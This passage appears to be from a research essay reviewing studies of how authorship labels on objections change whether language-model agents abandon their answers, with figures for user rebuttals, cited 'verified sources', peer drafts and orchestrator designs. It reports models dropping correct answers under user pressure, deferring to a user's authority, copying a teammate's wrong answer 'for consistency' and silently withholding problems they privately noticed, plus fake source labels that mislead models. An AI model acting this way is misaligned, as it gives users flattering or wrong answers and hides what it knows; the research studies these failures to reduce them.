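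Reasoning does not reverse the preference for the "own" label in every model. Qwen3.5-9B favoured that label before reasoning in the swap, where it multiplied the odds by 2.1, and after optional reasoning in the flip experiment, where it multiplied them by 1.8.

The closing instruction also differs. In Choi and colleagues' standard prompt, it seems to cover only the peer's answer. An agent can follow that instruction only if it has room to write about the peer's answer, and the swap left none because it forced an answer. The flip experiment gave models room to write but asked only for the correct answer in light of the new argument. So Llama may favour its own label by default and favour its peers when a prompt tells it to discuss them. This would explain all the results for Llama, but nobody has tested it directly.

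A test would need Llama-3.1-8B, one peer and the medicine questions. The experimenter would swap the labels under each of two closing instructions, one about the peer's answer and one about both answers, and record the model's preferred answer before and after the written reasoning. If the preference reversed only after the reasoning and only under the first instruction, the instruction would be the cause. If it reversed under both instructions, the reasoning itself would be the cause.

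### Which label the program removes

Until somebody runs that test, we can't assume that an orchestrator will reduce yielding by hiding authorship. The effect depends on which text loses its label and how that label influenced the model in that prompt.

Removing a label that attributes an objection to the agent itself should usually make the agent yield less. In the fence example, this would mean deleting "Your own review of this answer" from above the argument for ten. In the flip experiment, Qwen3.5-4B abandoned 83.0% of its correct answers when the wrong argument carried such a label and 64.3% when it didn't.

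Removing the "own" label from the agent's current answer can make the agent yield more often, if the label was helping it keep that answer. Mistral-7B is the clearest example in the anonymization experiment. On the GSM8K arithmetic questions, it took the peer's answer in 23.3% of disagreements with labels shown and 30.2% with labels hidden. By contrast, hiding the labels sharply reduced yielding for Qwen2.5-32B on medicine, where they had biased the model towards the peer's answer.

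The label "another AI" can also reduce yielding. In the follow-up on 20 dilemmas, GPT-5.4-mini adopted 7.5% of positions attributed to another AI assistant and 23.3% of those introduced by the neutral line, which named no source. The neutral line also omitted the words "Note that", so the wording may explain part of the difference. Still, an orchestrator that removed the AI label from a bad suggestion could make this model more likely to accept it.

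In a self-review pipeline, an orchestrator that hides all authorship removes the "own" label from both the draft and the critique. If the label adds weight wherever it appears, removing it from the draft makes the agent more likely to yield, while removing it from the critique makes the agent less likely to yield. None of these experiments measured the net effect. They also don't show how hiding the label affects an agent's response to good critiques. Nikeghbal and colleagues challenged only correct answers, the moral dilemmas have no correct answers, and the results of the swap are not split by whether the relabelled text was right. An "own" label that makes an agent accept a mistaken self-review may also make it accept a sound one, so hiding the label could prevent some corrections.

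The case is stronger for removing claims of authorship that the orchestrator can't confirm. Wang and Koch's models adopted positions they had never held because the prompt labelled those positions "your previous answer", and any agent, user or retrieved document could add a similar label. An orchestrator that keeps its own log can check the label against what the model wrote, and delete the label if there is no match.

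## Objections that come from a user or a claimed authority

A user's objection is usually labeled correctly, so checking authorship against a log won't remove the label. The objection also arrives in the user turn, which developers train chat models to answer helpfully, and it can be an instruction as well as a claim. If the person who asked the question says "The fence needs ten posts, not eleven", they may be both disputing the number and asking the model to write ten.

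Hiding that an objection came from the user prevents the agent from believing it just because the user made it, which is usually the aim. But it also hides the fact that the objection came from someone entitled to change the task.

### The same argument as a rebuttal and side by side

In *Challenging the Evaluator*, Kim and Khashabi (2025) tested whether an argument influences a model more when it comes as a user's reply. Eight models answered 300 multiple-choice questions from each of five benchmarks, with written reasoning. For each model, the researchers then picked between 328 and 594 questions that another model had answered differently. The tested model was right on about half of these questions, and the other model was right on the rest.

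They presented the other model's answer and reasoning in two ways:

- **Rebuttal:** The text is the user's next message after the tested model's answer, with a request to consider both and choose a final answer.
- **Side by side:** A new prompt contains the question and both answers, under the headings "First Response" and "Second Response", and asks which one is correct.

The side-by-side prompt doesn't identify the writer of either answer, so it hides the objector. It also hides which answer is the model's own.

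| Model | Right answers given up: rebuttal | Side by side | Wrong answers corrected: rebuttal | Side by side |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 27.5% | 22.3% | 45.6% | 41.1% |
| GPT-4.1 | 23.5% | 13.4% | 49.0% | 39.7% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 20.8% | 16.3% | 48.1% | 39.7% |
| GPT-4.1-nano | 66.5% | 56.1% | 80.3% | 73.6% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 26.8% | 35.7% | 46.6% | 54.5% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 80.3% | 43.4% | 91.6% | 69.7% |
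| Llama-4-Maverick | 49.6% | 25.7% | 80.6% | 55.6% |
| Llama-4-Scout | 66.7% | 35.5% | 89.1% | 71.3% |
| Average | 45.2% | 31.1% | 66.4% | 55.7% |

Seven of the eight models yielded more to the rebuttal, although DeepSeek-V3's differences are small enough to be chance. GPT-4o-mini did the opposite.

Kim and Khashabi describe models as deferring to a user although they can often identify the correct answer when the two answers are shown side by side. The evidence for the deference is stronger than the evidence that models can identify the correct answer. As with Subversion and Correction in the debates, accuracy depends on the gap between how often models give up right answers and how often they correct wrong ones. If right and wrong starting answers are equally common, and we ignore the few cases where a model gives a third answer, the average rates imply that models get about 61% of these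 disputed questions right after a rebuttal and 62% side by side, compared with 50% for guessing. Hiding the objector made the models much less likely to switch but hardly better at choosing the right answer. Most of the improvement came from Llama-3.3-70B and Llama-4-Scout, and three of the other models did slightly worse side by side.

The two prompts differ in more than the source of the objection. The rebuttal prompt instructs the model to reply with only a letter, while the side-by-side prompt requests an analysis of both arguments first. Some of the drop in yielding may therefore come from reasoning before answering. The paper doesn't mention shuffling the two responses, so a preference for the first or second position could also contribute. A cleaner test would request the same analysis in both formats.

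### When a claim reads as an instruction

The content of a rebuttal also mattered. On average, models adopted the other answer 56.1% of the time when they saw its full reasoning, 43.3% when half the sentences were missing, and 24.1% when they saw only the answer. Nikeghbal and colleagues dispute that longer arguments are always more persuasive. Going from one sentence to ten raised yielding by 10.5 percentage points in Qwen3.5-4B but had no reliable effect in GPT-5.1. Both results could be right, because Nikeghbal and colleagues asked for complete arguments at every length, while Kim and Khashabi cut steps out of existing ones.

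Wording had an even larger effect than reasoning. Kim and Khashabi compared two messages that gave an answer without any argument. The formal one was a request to assess "Answer: C" together with the model's earlier analysis, and the casual one was just "The answer should be C." Models switched 24.1% of the time after the formal message and 84.5% after the casual one. For DeepSeek-V3, the figures were 8.1% and 83.4%.

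Kim and Khashabi attribute the difference to casual assertiveness. I think obedience is at least as plausible, because "The answer should be C" can be an instruction about what to write and contains no request to reconsider. "Are you sure? I think the answer is C" is equally casual but harder to read as an order, and it changed models' answers 53.8% of the time. A model should obey a similarly worded request like "The heading should be blue", but obeying is a mistake on an exam question, where the user can't make C correct by asking for it.

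*XYEval* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026) allows a more direct comparison between advice and orders. It adds plausible but wrong suggestions from a user to tasks in six existing benchmarks, including SWE-bench Verified, which consists of bugs in real software projects. Most of the suggestions begin with "I think", so the original task and its correct solution are unchanged.

| Condition | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3.5 Flash |
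| --- | --- | --- |
| No misleading suggestion | 77.2% solved | 78.0% solved |
| Suggestion from the user | 68.8% | 70.8% |
| The same, plus a system instruction to follow suggestions exactly | 50.2% | 60.6% |

Turning the advice into an order lowered Gemini 3.1 Pro's score by another 18.6 points and Gemini 3.5 Flash's by another 10.2. Obedience may not explain all of the drop, because the system instruction also describes the user's suggestions as correct.

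Some agents treated the advice as an order without being told to. Wu and colleagues had a judge model classify the cases where an agent followed bad advice. In 31.6% of Gemini 3.1 Pro's cases, compared with 2.1% of GPT 5.5's, the agent either let the user override existing constraints or appealed to the user's authority, as in "I MUST obey the user." The most common failure for all five models was accepting the suggestion without examining it, which could also happen with an unsigned comment.

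An agent may also comply without being convinced. In simulated customer-service conversations, the private reasoning of three Gemini models usually identified the problem with the user's idea, but in 23% to 34% of those cases the models never mentioned it to the user. An agent changing its answer after an objection in the user's turn is therefore weak evidence that its belief changed.

### Deference to a cited source

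An objection can draw authority from a source it cites as well as from its sender. If a user writes that a fence-building manual gives the answer as ten posts, moving that sentence out of the user's turn hides who sent it but keeps the reference to the manual.

Kumar and Chopra (2026), in *Authority Bias in Language Models*, compared deference to a cited source with agreement with a user. They asked models trivia questions with two options, first without a hint and then with an endorsement of the wrong option, either "According to the verified source, the answer is…" or "I'm a domain expert and I'm pretty sure the answer is…". The endorsement came with the question, so the model had no earlier answer to defend. The table gives the rise in wrong answers, in percentage points, for five of the eight models.

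| Model | Verified source | User claiming expertise |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 79.3 | 20.8 |
| Gemma-4-26B | 78.1 | 15.2 |
| Grok-4.20 | 79.6 | 0.8 |
| GPT-5.4 | 34.5 | −3.1 |
| Gemini-3.1-Pro | −0.1 | −1.4 |

GPT-5.4 and Grok-4.20 practically ignored the user but still followed the source. The gap was narrower in the other three models. In Qwen3.5-27B, for instance, the user's endorsement had 85% as much effect as the source's.

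These two endorsements differ in wording, and one comes before the question while the other comes after it. Kumar and Chopra therefore tested three open-weight models with an identical claim, changing only the named speaker from "a verified expert source" to "the user". They measured how often the model gave the wrong option a higher probability than the right one. This rate was still higher with the expert source than with the user, by 20 points for Qwen3.5, 50 for GPT-OSS and 34 for OLMo-3.1. Moving the endorsement from after the options to before the question reduced these differences by at most 2.2 points.

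The source had more influence than the user in every version, but the size of its lead depended more on wording than on position. Its leads were less than half as large in a version that listed the speaker and the claim as separate fields as in one closer to the original sentences.

The controls show that the attribution matters, but not that all of the extra deference is bias. Unlike "the user", "verified expert" is a claim about reliability, so a reader who believed both labels would have some reason to prefer the expert, although anyone can type "verified" in front of a wrong answer.

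Kumar and Chopra also looked for the difference inside the models. A model's internal state as it reads a prompt is a long list of numbers. The researchers averaged the difference between the states with and without the source's endorsement to get a *direction*, then erased the part of the state that lay along it. They did the same for the user's endorsement. The table shows how agreement with the wrong answer changed, in percentage points.

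| Model | Direction erased | When a source endorsed it | When the user endorsed it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3.5-27B | Source | −69.6 | −16.8 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | User | −10.8 | −41.6 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | Source | −77.5 | +8.4 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | User | −9.4 | −16.1 |
| OLMo-3.1-32B | Source | −64.3 | −37.2 |
| OLMo-3.1-32B | User | 0.0 | −33.8 |

In Qwen3.5 and GPT-OSS, each erasure mainly affected the kind of deference it targeted. The separation was less complete in OLMo-3.1, where erasing the source direction reduced agreement with the user slightly more than erasing the user direction did. The method failed to separate the two kinds of deference in OLMo-2 and had little effect on Gemma-4, so the separation doesn't hold for language models in general.

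In a second intervention, the researchers kept the prompt unchanged and shifted the model's internal state at the endorsement from the source's pattern towards the user's. This closed 55% to 61% of the gap between the two speakers in the identical-claim version. Since the text was the same, the model's representation of the speaker seems to account for a good part of the difference.

A model that resists users may therefore still be easy to mislead with a citation. An orchestrator that hides the user but relays their objection under a heading like "Verified correction" could increase yielding in GPT-5.4. Yielding also depends on where the attribution appears. Qwen3.5-27B gave the endorsed wrong answer 84.9% of the time when the source's note accompanied the question, 41.0% when the same attribution was in a retrieved document, and 26.8% when it was in a system message.

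### Advice restated as the agent's own idea

The user also has to be hidden early, because agents sometimes repeat a user's bad advice as their own hypothesis, as Wu and colleagues noticed. To measure this, they had a judge model extract statements with an explicit author ("I think", "the user suggested") from two models' work on SWE-bench Verified and mark the ones about the misleading suggestion. First-person statements about the suggestion were more than twice as common as in runs where the user had not made it. The comparison runs are necessary because an agent may arrive at the same idea from the code.

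In one task, the user said that uncleaned input in the login forms had caused a bug in Django, a web framework. Gemini 3.5 Flash later wrote, "Initially, I thought this was just a data cleaning problem in the authentication forms".

The wording alone doesn't prove that the agent had mistaken the idea for its own, since the advice began with "I think" and the agent may have copied the phrasing. Nor does it prove that the agent followed the advice. "Initially, I thought" sounds like a description of an idea it had since dropped. But a false attribution can cause trouble in a pipeline even if it is only a habit of phrasing, as the fence example shows:

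1. The user writes that thirty divided by three is ten, so the fence needs ten posts.
2. The agent writes in its notes, "My first thought is that the fence needs ten posts."
3. The orchestrator deletes the user's message and all headings, then passes the notes to a reviewer.

The notes still contain the user's claim, in the agent's words. There is no label left to remove, and the log correctly records the agent as the author of the sentence. Keeping the user's message in the prompt is arguably worse, because the reviewer then sees what look like two separate votes for ten when both come from the user. The claim may gain further weight if the notes return to the agent under an "own" heading.

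Deleting the sentence wouldn't undo its effects either. By then, a coding agent may have opened the wrong files, written tests for the wrong cause and edited the wrong function. Wu and colleagues found that in failed runs, agents tended to accept the bad advice early, so it could influence much of their later work.

An orchestrator can avoid this only by acting before the agent reads the objection. It could record the agent's answer first and then show the objection, or run a second copy that never sees the objection and compare the results. The second option roughly doubles the computation, but it also works when the objection is part of the user's first message.

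### A user's claims and a user's requirements

The case for relaying a user's objection anonymously is that a claim is true or false whoever makes it. An agent that judges only the argument then loses nothing by not knowing who objected. This works for some objections. Here are three that a user could make to the answer of eleven posts, all in favour of ten:

| The user writes | Correct answer | What the agent needs to know about the source |
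| --- | --- | --- |
| "Thirty divided by three is ten, so it needs ten posts." | Eleven | Nothing |
| "I measured again, and the fence is only 27 metres long." | Ten | The writer has been to the site |
| "Leave out the post at the far end. I'll fix the rail to the wall." | Ten | The writer may change the task |

The first objection is factually wrong. The orchestrator can put both answers and their arguments, without names, in a new prompt. The agent then counts posts at 0, 3, 6 and so on up to 30 metres, gets eleven, and rejects the objection. Knowing that a user wrote it could only have made the agent more likely to give in. Kim and Khashabi recommend this kind of comparison to users who want to correct a model. But in their data, it lowered the share of wrong answers that were corrected from 66.4% to 55.7%, so a user who is right is less likely to get the error fixed.

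The second objection is also a claim, but the agent can't check it. An unsigned comment that the fence is 27 metres long contradicts the question, which gives 30, and the agent has no reason to prefer the comment. The orchestrator could keep the evidence without identifying the person by writing "Somebody who has measured the site reports 27 metres". This is still a source cue, and probably a strong one given how models respond to "verified source", so the orchestrator should add it only when the log supports it.

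The third objection is a requirement, so it changes the right number of posts rather than giving evidence about it. Suppose the orchestrator relays it as "Comment: the fence should have no post at the far end". In the question, the fence has a post at each end, so a careful agent will reject the comment as a mistake and keep eleven. That is sound reasoning from what the agent can see, but it gives the user the wrong fence.

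A better method is to edit the question so that it asks for the number of posts on a 30-metre fence with a post every 3 metres, including one at the start but none at the far end. The agent can then answer ten without knowing who asked for the change. The user's authority is now reflected in the task itself instead of in a label on the objection. The orchestrator has to confirm that the user sent the message, since the same sentence could come from a peer agent or a retrieved document.

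Real messages often combine an order with a factual claim. In "Just make it ten, thirty divided by three is ten", the claim is mistaken, and the user may be giving the order because of it. Ten evenly spaced posts over 30 metres, with one at each end, would be about 3.33 metres apart, which breaks the original requirement of 3 metres. The agent should point this out and ask which requirement the user wants to keep. If it thinks it is reading an anonymous comment, it can't ask the user unless the orchestrator passes the question back.

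Someone also has to sort users' messages into requirements and claims. Wu and colleagues tried a similar split, using Gemini 3.1 Pro to separate the problem description in each SWE-bench bug report from the user's suggested fix or diagnosis, if there was one. Of the 500 reports, 298 contained one. When they recombined the parts, Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 76.6% of the tasks, compared with 77.2% for the original reports, so the rewriting did little harm. Separating requirements from claims may be harder, because a suggested fix can be either.

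If the program treats a requirement as a claim, the agent may argue with it, but the user will probably notice and repeat the request. If the program treats a mistaken claim as a requirement, the mistake becomes part of the question, and no later agent or reviewer has a reason to challenge it. When a message is ambiguous, it is therefore safer for the program to ask the user than to guess.

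## Errors that persist when the source is hidden

Hiding who made an objection can prevent only the yielding that the label causes. In Choi and colleagues' clearest case, Qwen2.5-32B on medical questions, anonymization cut by 64% the rate at which agents gave up right answers to wrong peers, so more than a third of those errors remained. In the hand-off that Gong and colleagues studied, removing the label prevented practically no such errors.

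### A wrong draft next to good evidence

The downstream agent, or *receiver*, reads the upstream agent's draft alongside near-ideal evidence of its own, such as the exact passages that contain the answer. The receiver answers each question once with the draft and once with a placeholder such as "N/A" in its place. In the fence example, the receiver would have a site plan with eleven posts marked and a draft with the answer ten.

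GPT-4o-mini wrote the drafts. The receivers were GPT-4o-mini, DeepSeek-V3.2, Kimi K2.6, GLM-5 and Qwen3.6-Plus. A question counted as solvable for a receiver if the receiver answered it correctly without the draft in at least two of three runs. An *override* is a solvable question that the receiver gets wrong after reading the draft. The totals over all receivers in this table are sums of the published counts.

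| Benchmark | Task | Wrong drafts | Overrides, all receivers | Highest for one receiver |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| BIRD | Database queries | 61.3% | 24.1% | 32.0% (Kimi K2.6) |
| LBMusique | Multi-step questions | 43.8% | 13.7% | 22.0% (Kimi K2.6) |
| HotpotQA | Multi-step questions | 50.0% | 9.7% | 13.2% (GPT-4o-mini) |
| 2WikiMultihopQA | Multi-step questions | 13.3% | 6.7% | 9.1% (Kimi K2.6) |
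| DROP | Reading comprehension | 18.3% | 4.8% | 7.0% (Kimi K2.6) |

Over all 25 combinations, receivers lost 297 of 2,667 correct answers, or 11.1%. The paper's abstract describes the 32% as the effect of an incorrect message, but both percentages also count solvable questions for which the draft was right, so the risk after a wrong draft is higher. GPT-4o-mini lost 20.7% of its correct BIRD answers overall, but on the 92 BIRD questions with wrong drafts, it lost 11 of the 17 it answered correctly without the draft.

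### Copying the draft's answer

When a wrong draft led the receiver into a new error, the receiver usually repeated the draft's answer instead of making a different mistake. Gong and colleagues compared the two answers in 82 overrides, and 77 (94%) matched. The audit covers four receivers on HotpotQA and one on LBMusique, and it counts a partial overlap in wording as a match. In a separate set of 51 overrides, 45 of the receiver's answers matched the draft's character for character.

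A receiver might copy a draft's answer because it trusts its teammate or because it treats any answer in its prompt as evidence, and copying alone doesn't show which. In one HotpotQA case, the question was which director, Wayne Wang or W. D. Richter, is from the US. According to the evidence, Wang was born in Hong Kong and Richter in Connecticut, and DeepSeek-V3.2 answered Richter when it had no draft. When given a draft that answered Wang, it wrote that the teammate "oddly picks" Wang, but answered Wang anyway "for consistency".

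That sounds like deference to a colleague, but the model might have agreed for some other reason if nobody had said the draft was a teammate's.

The receivers did look at their evidence. Two annotators read 60 explanations that DeepSeek and Kimi wrote before an override and judged that nearly all cited the relevant passages. Asking for step-by-step reasoning did not reliably prevent overrides. On HotpotQA, GPT-5.4's override rate rose from 15% to 32% with such a prompt, although none of the changes on that benchmark was statistically significant.

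### The label control

For the label control, Gong and colleagues took HotpotQA questions that had a wrong draft and that the receiver could answer alone. They changed only the text that introduced the draft. The table gives the share of correct answers that each receiver lost.

| Text introducing the draft | GPT-4o-mini (64 questions) | DeepSeek-V3.2 (64) | Kimi K2.6 (70) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
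| No draft shown | 1.6% | 1.6% | 0.0% |
| "A teammate produced the following draft" | 26.6% | 15.6% | 4.3% |
| "An unverified tool produced the following draft" | 25.0% | 12.5% | 4.3% |
| "Candidate analysis", with no source | 28.1% | 15.6% | 8.6% |
| Teammate, plus a note that the evidence takes precedence | 25.0% | 10.9% | 5.7% |

GPT-4o-mini lost 17 correct answers when the draft was attributed to a teammate and 18 when it was unattributed. The model lost 16 when the source was called an unverified tool, and also 16 when it was told to put the evidence first.

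The samples are too small to exclude a modest label effect. For GPT-4o-mini and DeepSeek, equivalence tests placed most of the differences between labels within five percentage points, but five points is almost a fifth of GPT-4o-mini's override rate and a third of DeepSeek's. Kimi lost three answers with the teammate label and six without a label, which is too few to interpret. The same control on LBMusique had only 8 to 15 eligible questions per receiver, which is also too few to support a conclusion.

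The main experiment offers some indirect support. In the published templates for LBMusique, 2WikiMultihopQA and DROP, the draft appears under the headings "Reasoning" and "Initial Answer", which name no author. Receivers still lost correct answers on all three benchmarks.

### What the other controls exclude

Gong and colleagues also had another model rewrite the drafts to reach the opposite conclusion while keeping their format and much of their wording. If the draft did harm merely by adding text to the prompt, its conclusion wouldn't matter. On HotpotQA, it mattered a great deal:

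| Original draft | Accuracy with no draft | With the original | With the conclusion reversed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Wrong | 57.4% | 37.0% | 66.7% |
| Correct | 90.8% | 96.0% | 57.0% |

Accuracy moved in the expected direction in all 11 combinations of receiver and benchmark tested. The rewrites also changed the reasoning, so a second version changed only the final answer and at most one sentence stating the conclusion. DeepSeek still lost 13 of 51 correct answers on LBMusique and 10 of 80 on HotpotQA, and GPT-4o-mini had similar results. Kimi lost few, and no receiver lost more than one on BIRD. Where receivers lost a correct answer, the draft's reasoning still supported that answer, so they were following the stated conclusion rather than the label or the argument.

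Another possibility is that the draft anchors the receiver because it arrives before the receiver has formed a view. In the *delayed receipt* control, the receiver answered from the evidence first and read the draft afterwards. Answering first did not protect its correct answers on any of the four question-answering benchmarks. An orchestrator can therefore record an agent's answer before showing it an objection so that the answers can be compared, but this can't be relied on to keep the agent from abandoning a correct answer.

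Second attempts explain little of the loss on HotpotQA, as on BIRD. When both versions used the same two-step review, GPT-4o-mini correctly answered 34 of the questions with wrong drafts only without the draft, and five only with it.

### Answer changes without any peer

Second attempts matter more in debates, because the disputed questions are the ones on which the model is least settled. *Not All Flips Are Conformity* separates changes that come from answering again from those that follow a peer's answer. Five GPT-4o agents answered questions from MMLU-Pro, a harder version of the MMLU exam benchmark. When they disagreed on a question, each agent answered it again in three separate runs, each starting from its first answer. The agent saw nothing from its peers in the first run, only their answers in the second, and their answers and reasoning in the third.

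The paper sorts the 5,200 cases in that order, so any change in the run without peers counts as instability, whatever happened in the other two runs.

| Behaviour | Cases | Right to wrong | Wrong to right | Wrong to wrong |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Changed without seeing peers | 1,923 (37.0%) | 452 | 727 | 744 |
| Stable alone, but took a peer's answer after seeing answers | 960 (18.5%) | 295 | 349 | 316 |
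| Took a peer's answer only after seeing reasoning | 487 (9.4%) | 166 | 146 | 175 |
| Other changes | 143 (2.8%) | | | |
| Never changed | 1,687 (32.4%) | | | |

The paper calls the second row *strict conformity*. It makes up 29.3% of the 3,277 cases in which the agent's answer was stable when it worked alone. An ordinary before-and-after count would have given a much higher figure, because agents changed their answer in 46.9% of all cases after seeing their peers' answers. In more than half of those cases, the agent also changed its answer when it saw no peers' answers, though not always to the same one.

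The split between instability and conformity is approximate. A single run without peers can't identify every unstable agent, so some of the 960 would probably have changed anyway. In a check on GPQA, pairs of identical independent calls gave different answers 22.4% of the time. The opposite error is also possible, because an agent that changed alone in one run may have changed in another because of its peers. Instructions also matter, since asking the model to reconsider a fixed earlier answer changed 16.7% of answers, compared with 8.8% for asking it to answer again.

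Strict conformity also differs from biased yielding. The three runs varied how much of its peers' work the agent saw, not who was said to have written it. Of the 960 switches, 349 corrected a wrong answer, so preventing every switch would have lowered the agents' individual accuracy.

The agents' majority vote was right on 77.35% of all 4,900 questions both after full debate and after they had only reconsidered alone, but debate used 57% more tokens. Bertalanič and Fortuna (2026), in *The Cost of Consensus*, also found that debate used more tokens without improving accuracy. In their teams of ten copies of Qwen2.5-7B, Llama-3.1-8B or Ministral-3-8B, debate used 2.1 to 3.4 times as many tokens as isolated self-correction, with equal or lower accuracy.

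### A repeated answer with no speaker

The hand-off drafts contained reasoning as well as an answer. In *Most LLM Conformity Needs No Speaker*, Hu and Qu (2026) removed both the reasoning and the speaker. They had six open-weight models with 1.5 to 9 billion parameters answer questions from seven datasets. A program then inserted six lines asserting whichever wrong option the model gave the highest probability, and asked the question again with the model's first answer still in the conversation. They read the new answer from the model's probabilities, before it could write any reasoning.

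| Inserted text | Correct answers abandoned |
| --- | --- |
| A request to double-check | 10.3% |
| Six neutral reminders | 19.7% |
| "The answer is X", six times, with no speaker | 66.5% |
| The same lines from "Person 1" to "Person 6" | 57.4% |
| The same lines from a panel of expert professors | 79.4% |

Persuasion doesn't account for all of the 66.5%. When the six lines asserted the correct answer, models that had already chosen it still switched away from it 25.7% of the time, so the strange insertion seems to cause some changes by itself. The content clearly matters too, because asserting an option that didn't exist lowered the rate to 15.2%. In a version without answer options, the unattributed assertion changed 75.4% of correct answers, but asking again changed about 49%.

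Hu and Qu conclude that most apparent conformity remains without a speaker, and that source attribution adds to it. The expert panel did increase yielding, but the plain person labels reduced it on average, so hiding them would have made these models more vulnerable. The effect varied by model. Removing the person labels raised Qwen2.5-7B's yielding rate from 60.9% to 91.8% but lowered Llama-3.1-8B's from 77.8% to 68.6%.

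The gap was even wider with a single line instead of six. In a test of those two models on two datasets, one unattributed assertion overturned 91.6% of correct answers, while the same assertion from one named speaker overturned 51.3%. A label that discredits the text can also help. When the prompt described the six lines as an unrelated random string, the models still gave up 52.0% of their correct answers, compared with 85% to 99% for other descriptions such as "a person" or "a database".

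The result for named people was different when answers were longer. In *The Judge is Part of the Experiment*, four small open-weight models wrote answers of one to three sentences, then revised them after reading other answers. The prompt presented the other answers either as plain "candidate answer text" or as the views of six named people. Attributing them to people lowered scores by 0.07 to 0.15 points. The judges rated known right answers 1.59 points above known wrong ones, so replacing 5 to 9 right answers in every 100 with wrong ones would lower scores by roughly the same amount.

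The ratings don't separate correct content from incorrect content, so agents may have accepted more wrong claims from named people or fewer right ones. A title had a clearer effect. On TruthfulQA, a benchmark of common misconceptions, the models' measured support for a wrong claim averaged 14.2% with no peers and 25.5% after six people had endorsed it. Support reached 39.7% when one of the six had a title such as "team leader". The paper gives no matching figure for the plain-text condition, so it is unclear how much of that support would remain without names.

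### Why labels mattered in the debates

Choi and colleagues' debates and the hand-off differ in what their labels distinguish.

| | Debate | Hand-off |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Texts to weigh | The agent's own answer and a peer's | One draft and the receiver's evidence |
| Words that hiding removes | "Your" and "other" | "Teammate" or "tool" |
| Other changes to the prompt | Grouping, order and what the closing instruction covers | None intended |
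| Answers without peer input | Varied enough for copies of one model to disagree | Usually correct |

The debate labels identify the agent's own answer, whereas the hand-off labels identify only the kind of outsider who wrote the draft, and the receiver has no competing text marked "yours". Whether a text is the agent's own seems to have more influence than which kind of outsider wrote it. Wang and Koch traced most of the label effect in GPT-4o to the word "your", while Dietrich found that hiding the names of peer models changed little.

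Read this way, the two results are compatible. Gong and colleagues tested labels that usually have little influence, but did not test a draft attributed to the receiver itself, a user or an expert. Kumar and Chopra's "verified source" and the expert panel show that some outside labels can greatly increase yielding.

Part of the debate effect may also come from the other changes to the prompt. Placing the receiver's own earlier answer in the hand-off prompt, with and without the word "your", would test the explanation more directly.

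The role of evidence is harder to judge. Having the right passages could make labels less important, because the receiver has less need to rely on a source's reputation. But receivers often copied the draft even when they had the right passages and so had less need to rely on it.

### When removing the draft helps

If the draft's content causes the error, an orchestrator can withhold the whole draft instead of just its label. For GPT-4o-mini on BIRD, withholding the draft raised accuracy by 10.9 percentage points when the draft was wrong, but lowered it by 20.7 points when the draft was correct, because the receiver lost help it needed.

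The orchestrator therefore needs an error detector, and what matters is the detector's *precision*, the share of flagged drafts that really are wrong. Suppose removing a wrong draft gains *G* points on average and removing a correct one loses *L*. With precision *p*, removal breaks even when

$$pG = (1-p)L, \qquad \text{so} \qquad p = \frac{L}{G+L}.$$

For BIRD, this gives 20.7/31.6, or about 66%. Gong and colleagues report break-even values for BIRD and 2WikiMultihopQA, and the LBMusique values below follow from their other figures. Gong and colleagues also tried Gemini 2.5 Pro as a detector and withheld the drafts it flagged.

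| Benchmark | Gain, wrong drafts | Loss, correct drafts | Break-even precision | Detector's precision | Accuracy, before → after |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| BIRD | 10.9 | 20.7 | 66% | 91.8% | 40.0% → 46.0% |
| LBMusique | 6.7 | About 19 | About 74% | 81.1% | 53.9% → 55.3% |
| 2WikiMultihopQA | 1.7 | 25.4 | 94% | 35.0% | 74.2% → 73.0% |

Accuracy rose on the two benchmarks where the detector beat the break-even value and fell on the one where it didn't, although the last two changes are too small to mean much by themselves. 2WikiMultihopQA is difficult for any detector because only 16 of its 120 drafts were wrong, so even a low false-alarm rate flags many correct drafts, and because GPT-4o-mini gained almost nothing when a wrong draft was removed.

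Giving the flagged questions to a different model, again without the draft, worked better. Accuracy reached 49.3% on BIRD, 61.4% on LBMusique and 76.9% on 2WikiMultihopQA. Much of that improvement probably comes from using a more capable model. Across eight replacement models on BIRD, each model's accuracy without any draft explained 77% of the variation in how much it recovered.

Making an agent less willing to yield has the same drawback as removing drafts. In *Not All Flips Are Conformity*, a model without access to the correct answers picked out the 20% of cases in which an agent was most likely to take a peer's answer. Telling the agent to think independently in those cases reduced harmful switches by 1.4 percentage points and helpful ones by 2.1, with no detectable gain in accuracy.

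Pointing to the specific mistake is more selective than giving a general warning. When Gong and colleagues told the receiver exactly where the draft conflicted with the evidence, it recovered more answers than after a general warning, and a false location brought no improvement. However, the researchers knew the correct answers, which a working orchestrator would not. An orchestrator that has only a log of past results could pass on the draft with its author's track record and let the receiver decide how much weight to give the draft.

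## What is lost when reliability is hidden

A critic's past accuracy is evidence about whether its next objection is right. An agent that can't tell critics apart can't use that evidence, which is a serious argument against hiding the source. An invented example shows how much an agent could lose, and when it would still be better off not knowing who the critic is.

### A good reviewer and a poor one

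Suppose an author agent answers questions that each have two possible answers, and gets 70% of the questions right. Reviewer A is right 90% of the time and reviewer B 60%. Each reviews half of the questions, and their errors are independent of the author's. A reviewer objects whenever its answer differs from the author's. The author can't judge the arguments, so it can only follow an objection or ignore it.

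| Out of 200 questions | Reviewer A | Reviewer B | Both together |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Questions reviewed | 100 | 100 | 200 |
| Right objections | 27 | 18 | 45 |
| Wrong objections | 7 | 28 | 35 |
| Share of objections that are right | 79% | 39% | 56% |

B is right on 60% of all questions but on only 39% of those where it objects, because B is usually wrong when it disagrees with a better author. B also objects more often than A, so most unlabelled objections come from the worse reviewer.

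The author's final accuracy depends on what it knows and how it uses it:

| What the author does | Accuracy on A's half | Accuracy on B's half | Overall |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Knows who objects, follows A and ignores B | 90% | 70% | 80% |
| Can't tell them apart, follows both | 90% | 60% | 75% |
| Can't tell them apart, ignores both | 70% | 70% | 70% |
| Trusts B for its title and ignores A | 70% | 60% | 65% |

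Without names, the author does best by following every objection, since 56% of them are right. It then scores five points lower than it would by using the names well, but ten points higher than it would if it were misled by a critic's title.

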